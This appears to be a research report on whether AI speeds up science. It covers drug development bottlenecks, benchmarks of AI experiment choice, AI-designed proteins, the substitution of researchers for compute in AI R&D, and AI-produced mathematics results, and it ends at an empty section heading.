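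Suppose a geneticist knows that a fault lies in one of 1,000 stretches of a chromosome. A test takes a week and shows which side of a chosen point the fault is on. If the geneticist runs one test a week and each test halves the remaining stretches, the search takes ten weeks. Running nine tests at once, at evenly spaced points along the chromosome, cuts the search to three weeks, and running 999 cuts it to one. If the geneticist could first rule out 900 stretches by reasoning, one test a week would still take seven weeks. Finding the fault in less than a week would require a faster test.

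### Cheaper screening, dearer drugs

In drug development, the number of experiments stopped being the main limit decades ago. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. This trend is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Meanwhile, a chemist's yearly output of drug-like molecules rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing a library of them against a protein later fell tenfold. The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, but the cost of developing a drug never fell nearly as much as screening improved.

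Stricter regulation and competition from cheap, effective older drugs explain some of this. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley argue that another reason is that laboratory tests are often poor predictors of what will help patients.

A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Every compound has a true value to patients and a score on a laboratory test. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. A company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. On average, its true value is

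ρ × (average highest score among N compounds)

measured in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds tested | True value of the winner at ρ = 0.4 | True value of the winner at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds at a correlation of 0.5 does better than one that tests 10,000 at 0.4. To match 10,000 tests at 0.5, a company at 0.4 would need about 800,000. The highest score rises very slowly with the number of tests, because chance variation in the scores is thin-tailed, while a better correlation makes every score a better guide to the compound's real quality. Scannell and Bosley likewise find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of tests.

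They add that many drug researchers would consider a change of 0.1 small or impossible to detect. So an AI system could greatly improve drug discovery, or make it worse, and people might not know which until results came back from patients.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest that the problem grew worse because companies have little reason to keep working on a disease once a test that predicts well has led to good drugs for it. The diseases that remain tend to be those without such a test. Killing bacteria in a dish was a good guide to curing infections, for example, but researchers on Alzheimer's disease have no comparable test.

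### How much time is left in the clinic

A 2021 analysis by the trade association BIO and two partners, covering trials from 2011 to 2020, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the start of human trials to approval. Phase 1, which mainly checks safety, took 2.3 years. Phase 2, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, took 3.6 years, and the larger phase 3 trials took 3.3. Regulatory review took the other 1.3 years. Only 7.9 percent of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval.

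In an older industry estimate, Steven Paul and colleagues (2010) put the work before human trials at about five and a half years. If AI did all of that work instantly, a 16-year process would take 10.5 years, which is 1.5 times as fast. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that AI tools could also shorten the clinical phases by more than 20 percent. With a 20 percent saving there as well, the whole process would still be less than twice as fast.

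Better predictions could raise the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. Most candidates fail in phase 2, and only about 29 percent get through it. If AI chose candidates well enough to double that share, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce twice as many approvals, provided companies could pay for twice as many phase 3 trials.

The early evidence on AI-designed drugs is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the industry average. Only about 40 percent had passed phase 2, which is close to the industry average given the small sample. AI may be better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at identifying which biological process to target.

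One promising exception is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug works. As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

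### A growing queue of untested ideas

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and scientists say they do. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The first two sources show what scientists use AI for, but the findings about speed are self-reports from the survey.

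The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 45-hour week, that is like hiring about one extra scientist for every five. But people can misjudge such savings badly. In a 2025 trial by the AI evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists in the survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved verifying its output. The participants came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users.

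A longer queue of hypotheses helps somewhat because a laboratory can pick the best from it. But by the screening formula, the one it picks from 1,000 hypotheses is only about 30 percent better than the one it picks from 100, however good the laboratory is at judging them.

### Minutes to search, months to test

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a search of this kind, done with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. The data came from mice in which scientists had disrupted disease-linked genes one at a time and recorded the effects in more than 7.7 million brain cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 1,946 AI agents connected these results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes.

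The researchers estimate that one person would need several months to a year, but they did not time anyone. In 60 blinded judgements comparing the agents' reports with those of a single agent, experts preferred the many-agent version 45 times and the single-agent version 10 times, with 5 ties. The experts chose the better interpretation, but nobody has yet tested whether the explanations are true. One lead connects a disrupted gene to cholesterol production and possibly to the death of brain cells. If a person would have found this lead in six months, and testing it takes a year, the agents would make the whole project 1.5 times as fast.

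Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes agents that searched DNA for unfamiliar protein families with only high-level direction from scientists. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that around 950 agents searched more than 200,000 sequences, and that laboratory tests then confirmed the finding. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do in nature. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat, long before anyone made it into a tool.

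Protein design has gone further, because laboratories can test hundreds of designs together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five target proteins. According to Ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news service, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a binding rate of 19 percent, though on its own set of targets.

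Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 27 percent of its agents' designs bound (354 of 1,320), compared with the 10 to 15 percent that is typical today. The agents achieved this by operating existing specialist models. To be 95 percent sure of at least one design that binds, a laboratory needs 26 designs at a success rate of 11 percent, but only 10 at 27 percent. Targets differ in difficulty, however, which this calculation ignores. None of the agents' 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly bound.

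The agents finished designing in 24 to 48 hours, while the laboratory tests took weeks. A higher hit rate saves materials and bench space within one round of tests, but it saves weeks only when it makes a second round unnecessary. Anthropic notes that binding is only the first step towards a drug.

### Can AI choose the next experiment?

AI would save more time if it could pick the few experiments worth doing. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this in *LabBench* with 20 tasks taken from the records of drug and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at some point and had to decide what to do next. Biologists checked the tasks, and each answer was graded against the laboratory's own interpretation and decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

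GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 each met just under 30 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4 percent. Agents met 47 percent of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21 percent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

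In one task, a compound that kills cells also switched on a signal very early, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues then added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, and its score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15. Similar hints corrected all five decisions they tried them on. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed, but people who knew the answer wrote the hints, and much of an experimenter's skill lies in picking the one consideration that matters.

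LabBench reports no score for human experts, and the laboratory's actual choice may not always have been the best. Gamow Labs, which made LabBench, also offers to produce such tasks for AI developers.

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) instead measured choices by their results. An agent ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year, choosing temperature, carbon dioxide, lighting and ventilation for each crop. Each crop took 180 days, and stopping it early wasted it. The agent then recommended one set of conditions, which the benchmark scored by profit in weather the agent had not seen. Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 sites and compared the models with a standard grower's setting and with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past results to choose the next trial.

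| Method | Profit before any experiments, euros per square metre | Profit after a year of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.3 | 33.6 |
| Standard grower's setting | 29.3 | no experiments |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.4 | 28.0 |

After a year of experiments, the models did about as well as the grower's setting, which a grower could have given them on the first day. But the optimiser had the unfair advantage of starting from that setting, and Ding and Feng had tuned it on other sites. In a pilot study, a plain version without these advantages ended 7.3 euros below the grower's setting. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for much of the optimiser's lead over the models, and a language model with the same knowledge might do as well. Stronger models might also do better. The simulated greenhouse does not closely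 match a real one.

The models nearly always planted all four compartments, waited for the harvest, and then planted again. They could have staggered the crops and used early readings to plan the next ones. The optimiser did this, but the readings didn't improve its results. A thousand copies of the best possible agent would still have to share four compartments and would see at most two generations of crops.

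### Robots, simulations and shorter tests

Automated laboratories can run more experiments at once. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The trial tested more than 36,000 recipes in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse each batch and propose the next. Even 100 batches would have needed only about four days of GPT-5's time, so running the robots, waiting for reactions and getting supplies probably took up most of the two months.

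Some small things went wrong. GPT-5 once included so many ingredients that its recipe called for a negative amount of water, and technicians had to increase the total volume. The task was also unusually suitable for automation, because the protein's glow makes success easy to measure and nobody has to wait for cells to grow.

Materials research shows how hard it is to speed up experiments without misreading the results. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The lab stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student then has to fix the problem, sometimes remotely. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned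 whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that robots can't make the experiments themselves shorter. But researchers can sometimes measure something that changes sooner. Trials of HIV drugs became much shorter in the 1990s, when regulators accepted the amount of virus in the blood as evidence instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. Early signs can mislead, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. AI could find better early signs, but researchers would have to run some long trials to check them.

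Simulation can replace a laboratory experiment altogether. The strongest example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which now predicts many protein structures within minutes. Hill and Stein estimate that determining one structure in the laboratory costs about $120,000. However, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. No comparable collection of data exists on what new drugs do in the whole human body, so simulating a clinical trial is much harder.

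AI may also be better at choosing experiments than LabBench suggests. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist, an AI system, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, Peltz's drugs showed no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If the five had been divided at random, both of the drugs that worked would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time.

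Co-Scientist also took two days to suggest an explanation of how some superbugs spread resistance. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade establishing the same explanation. Having the idea at the start might have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it, along with any of the other four explanations on Co-Scientist's list that seemed plausible.

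### Timing the whole path

In Benjamin Jones's task model, better thinking does little to speed up research while experiments remain slow. Measuring the time from a hypothesis to a validated result is the most direct way to find out whether AI has changed this. That requires recording when someone wrote the hypothesis down, when its test began and ended, and when another group confirmed the result. The gaps between these dates would show what slows research. A long wait before testing would suggest a shortage of laboratory space, while a long test would suggest that the biology itself is slow. Many repeated tests would suggest that each experiment reveals too little.

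To measure a laboratory's speed, researchers would have to include hypotheses that failed or are still waiting, because counting only finished ones would make a laboratory with a huge backlog look fast. If a laboratory tests 20 hypotheses a year and has 40 in its queue, a new one waits about two years. If AI doubles the queue and the pace of testing stays the same, the wait grows to four years, even if the researchers feel more productive.

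A fair trial would give AI to some laboratories but not to others with the same equipment and budgets, and count the validated results each produced. In slow fields, the trial would have to run for years, but many of the dates are already in laboratory notebooks and trial registries.

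## Whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power in AI research

Most AI experiments are computations, in which researchers train a model with some change to its design or data and see whether it does better. More chips let them run more experiments at once and, up to a point, finish each one sooner. The two main inputs to AI research are therefore researchers and research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for serving customers. Companies pay for both, so economists can study what companies buy when one gets cheaper. Whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of other inputs matters more in AI than in other fields, because AI companies may soon be able to multiply their researchers much faster than factories can multiply chips.

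### A ceiling on the speedup

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) presents the case that limited compute will hold research back, then argues against it. As in Benjamin Jones's model, a fixed input caps the speed of progress if σ is below 1. When research labour and compute have equal weight, the cap is 2^(−1/θ) times today's speed, where θ is Jones's bottleneck parameter. The research group Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes θ about −0.4, so even an unlimited number of researchers would make AI software improve only 5.7 times as fast as today.

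| Research labour, with compute unchanged | Speed at σ = 0.71 | Speed at σ = 0.83 | Speed at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | unlimited |

The choice of column makes little difference with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times the labour the results differ by a factor of more than six. The results also depend on the weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds instead of half, the ceiling at σ = 0.71 would be only 2.8.

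### What four AI companies bought

Findings from a washing-machine factory may not apply to an AI laboratory, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs should be easy to substitute.

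Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, is 2.58. At that value, adding researchers could speed up research without limit, even if computing power stayed fixed. They then tried a version which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to their company's largest AI models, so each experiment grows as those models do. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

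The same purchases can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has led to a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest model also needs 1,000 times as much compute as before. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to researchers, and the company can run only a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold change in relative price has led to a tenfold change in experiments per researcher, so σ is 0.5.

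Whitfill and Wu found the same split in every variation they tried, and they see advantages in both versions. The compute version uses better data. However, if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed the estimate completely.

They concede that the data are weak. No company publishes its research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the frontier-experiment version. It means the number of frontier experiments each company could run never changed, so the estimate depends entirely on how many people the companies employed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork. Companies also chose their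 staff and compute together while everything was growing, so the relationship may not be causal.

### Ways around the ceiling

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose experiments better, and stop unpromising ones early. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

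A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't let companies run more of them, because companies use the computing power they save to train more capable models. Davidson responds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, as the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

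This is a good reply, but the formula limits what it can establish. At σ = 0.71, no amount of extra labour can make up for more than a 5.7-fold fall in experiments. If near-frontier experiments fell by more than that without slowing progress, either σ is higher than 0.71 or smaller experiments can largely replace near-frontier ones. Davidson gives no figure for the fall, so the argument mainly counts against a σ close to zero.

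Economists have usually estimated σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Davidson is right that nobody should rely on such estimates when labour grows a thousandfold, but the same caution applies to assuming a high σ. The history of AI covers a much wider range, as Greenblatt and Lifland observed, but over that history computing power grew far more than the number of researchers did. A surge in AI researchers would instead make compute scarcer relative to researchers, which has never happened in AI research.

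Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because companies find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could certainly plan the changes that quickly, but they might need a lot of scarce compute to test whether the new methods worked.

The least convincing argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, but other researchers have given lower guesses.

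Davidson expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would not matter much until AI labour was at least a thousand times the human contribution. In 2025 he put the chance of an extreme software explosion, in which better software alone does as much for AI training within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in chips, at 10 to 40 percent.

### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would rise 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its usual pace. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), they guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already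 a backlog waiting for chips.

If labour and compute count equally and researchers never duplicate work, those guesses correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. Any duplication would make these figures higher, because it would explain part of the shortfall. The guesses came from only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, who were estimating something nobody has seen.

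Some researchers thought better experimental design would save a great deal of compute, while others thought people already designed experiments well. They also disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. One pointed out that training from human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models could have rejected one of the field's most useful ideas. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model, uses little compute, so extra researchers might help more there.

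For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some of these researchers saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. The worry is common, but the count doesn't measure how much faster research would go with more people and the same chips.

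### Getting more from each chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one of Davidson's proposed ways around limited computing power, which is to choose better experiments. AI models and human experts worked on eight new research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. Participants could describe experiments and interpret the results but could not write the code, which the same AI coding agent wrote for everyone. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and five days in total.

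Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically have matched an expert who used all 40 hours in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

In the formula, skill at choosing experiments acts like more compute, so it raises the ceiling on research speed. If researchers could learn as much from one chip as others learn from 2.3, the ceiling at σ = 0.71 would rise from 5.7 times today's speed to 13 times. Adding researchers who are no better at choosing experiments only brings progress closer to the old ceiling.

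More thought per experiment may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, it became 1.38 times as efficient, while total cost rose by about half. The range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no change, so the gain could be due to chance. The model also began writing down numerical predictions before each experiment and deciding in advance what result would make it stop.

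It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a leading AI company. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so they did not test whether models can pick good ones. The problems also fit on one chip and come with a quick, reliable score. When they removed the score from four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was noise, while the best experts did so from the start.

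None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent much.

The trend is also less clear than the headline suggests. The leading models' efficiency with compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months. Anyone who expects AI research to accelerate sharply has to decide which trend to extrapolate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster one into an existing forecasting model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, the chance that improving research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent.

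### Forty-five times the code

If compute were no obstacle, AI companies that have already automated much of their programming should be speeding up enormously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported in October 2026 that a company securities filing put the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times.

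Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write code they would not have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but no company would have had an engineer work on them for that long.

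Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. If coding took half of the working day and became 45 times as fast, the researcher would finish the whole job just under twice as fast. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the result, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. Researchers also still have to wait for chips to run the experiment once the code is ready.

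Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August is closer to what we want to know. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains. If Claude did that work without using any staff time, people would have about a third more time for the rest. Claude might also help them do the rest faster, which the 26 percent doesn't measure.

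In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Both statements can be true if compute is a bottleneck, and the disagreement is about how much it limits progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an increase in staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. With equal weights, Anthropic's estimate implies a σ of about 0.5 and Redwood's guess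 implies about 0.74. A real fourfold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's, and nobody measures the pace of AI research well enough to tell those apart. A thousandfold gain, however, would make progress 2 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate and about 6 times as fast under Redwood's.

### More copies and abler copies

So far, this report has used "research labour" to mean the number of AI researchers combined with what they can do. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows why a company needs progress in both. In its model, research consists of many necessary tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited copies can multiply research output by only about 6, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can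 do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370.

More capable AI isn't enough by itself either. Suppose AI can do every research task, but the company's chips can run only enough copies to do ten times the work of its human staff. Research output then can't exceed 11 times what the staff produce alone. To increase it further, the company has to make each copy use less computing power.

Tadepalli estimates whether each kind of progress is fast enough to keep research accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. For each doubling of cumulative research, the efficiency of AI systems has doubled 1.07 times, barely above the threshold of 1, and the range of tasks they can do has doubled 3.45 times. Both ranges of uncertainty extend well below 1, and both kinds of progress are fast enough in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. A more dependable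 result is that efficiency grows more slowly than the range of tasks in 80 percent of simulations, so the computing power needed to run AI researchers may matter more than the range of tasks they can do.

The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, as Tadepalli stresses, so its results are too optimistic if that compute is scarce. The same chips can often run either AI researchers or their experiments. A company that moved half of its experimental compute to running more AI researchers would halve its maximum research speed, from 5.7 to 2.8 times today's speed at σ = 0.71.

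### How to measure the elasticity

An experiment could measure σ directly by varying the number of researchers and the amount of compute separately. Teams of AI agents would suit it well, because the agents could be identical copies and organisers could assign them at random. Every team would work on the same problem, such as reducing a small language model's errors on unseen text, until it reached a set score. Some teams would have more agents, some more chips and some more of both. The organisers would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the agents' experiments.

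The teams with more agents and more chips are essential, because a shortage of chips can look like crowding. Increasing both together would show the effect of crowding, and any further shortfall in the teams with only more agents would come from the shortage of chips. The predictions below assume that λ is 0.75 and that labour and compute count equally.

| Change | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 1 | Speed if σ = 2 |
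|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the agents, same compute | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times the agents, same compute | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 13 times |
| 100 times the agents and the compute | 32 times | 32 times | 32 times |

An experiment with a fourfold increase would need many repetitions to tell these values apart, but a hundredfold increase would separate them easily. Testing teams with more compute and the same number of agents would show whether the equal weights are right.

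The organisers would then have to repeat the experiment with larger models to check whether improvements found on the small ones still worked. If they did, researchers could keep testing ideas on small models even as the largest models grew, and Whitfill and Wu's high estimate of σ would be more believable. If most of the improvements failed, testing ideas for each new generation of models would require larger experiments, and extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

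## What large numbers of AI researchers have achieved so far

Mathematics is the best place to look for signs that AI systems escape the limits that hold back large human teams. Mathematicians need no laboratory and hardly any computing power for experiments, so a shortage of equipment can't hide what extra researchers contribute. Mathematics is also where automated researchers had their clearest successes in 2026.

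### A thousand copies of one engineer

A thousand copies of one good engineer might not do a thousand times the engineer's work, because they would share the engineer's blind spots. If the engineer would never think of an approach, the copies probably wouldn't either. But they would work quickly, need no training and share complete notes, and Trammell adds that they presumably wouldn't leave to found a competitor.

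How much the blind spots matter depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a single copy solves one problem in ten. If the failures are bad luck, 50 copies working separately have a more than 99 percent chance of solving any given problem. If every copy can solve only the same tenth of the problems, a thousand copies will solve no more than one does. Someone who had seen only one attempt at each problem could not tell these cases apart.

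The benefit of adding copies of an AI system also depends on whether they work on the same problem. A thousand copies fixing a thousand unrelated bugs should do close to a thousand times the work of one copy, because they don't need different ideas from one another. Copies working on one hard problem do need different ideas, and current systems are worse at this than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects that to change because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and developers could eventually train copies to think differently from one another.

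### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The recent annual rate is therefore 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the 1992–2025 average.

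Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the idea that AI systems mostly search for counterexamples, a task that is easy to divide among many copies because each can check different cases.

The figures probably overstate how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving, because AI companies chose famous problems, while most mathematicians work on questions that few papers mention. The pace also can't last on this list, since the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. Tao also worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to get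 there first. Researchers who keep their plans secret are more likely to duplicate one another's work.

The count doesn't separate the number of AI researchers from their ability. We need to know how many agents worked on each problem to do that. OpenAI has published figures for two very different efforts.

### Ten thousand agents, then one

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, and a few others. About 88 hours later, a group of around 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI also checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every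 step.

A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

| | Navier–Stokes, September | Typical October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | very roughly 1 to 20 million |
| Cost at public prices | about $6.5 million | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |
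| Outcome | one problem solved | 372 results from about 4,000 problems tried |

The September token count comes from OpenAI, and the price of those tokens comes from Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) bases the October estimates on OpenAI's statement that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

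Most of the October results therefore came more from the model's ability than from the number of agents. In mid-2025, the best models had only just matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fifteen months later, a single agent was settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer. The 2025 models probably could not have done the same, no matter how many copies were run.

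The number of attempts still mattered in October. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of about 9 percent. At that rate, 400 problems would have produced about 37. The agents didn't need to communicate, so this kind of research can be divided among them almost perfectly, and its λ is close to 1 until suitable problems run out. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 percent of the results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases.

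The release does not show how many of the remaining 3,600 or so problems more attempts would solve. If the failures were bad luck and each attempt had a 9 percent chance of success, ten more attempts at each problem would solve about 60 percent of them. If the failures came from consistent weaknesses in the model, ten more attempts would solve almost none. OpenAI could find out by running the same model on these problems again.

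OpenAI reported its failures this time. At the start of August, it had announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison reads the announcement as saying that each solution cost about $2,000 in tokens, and he noted that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

### What the 10,000 agents added

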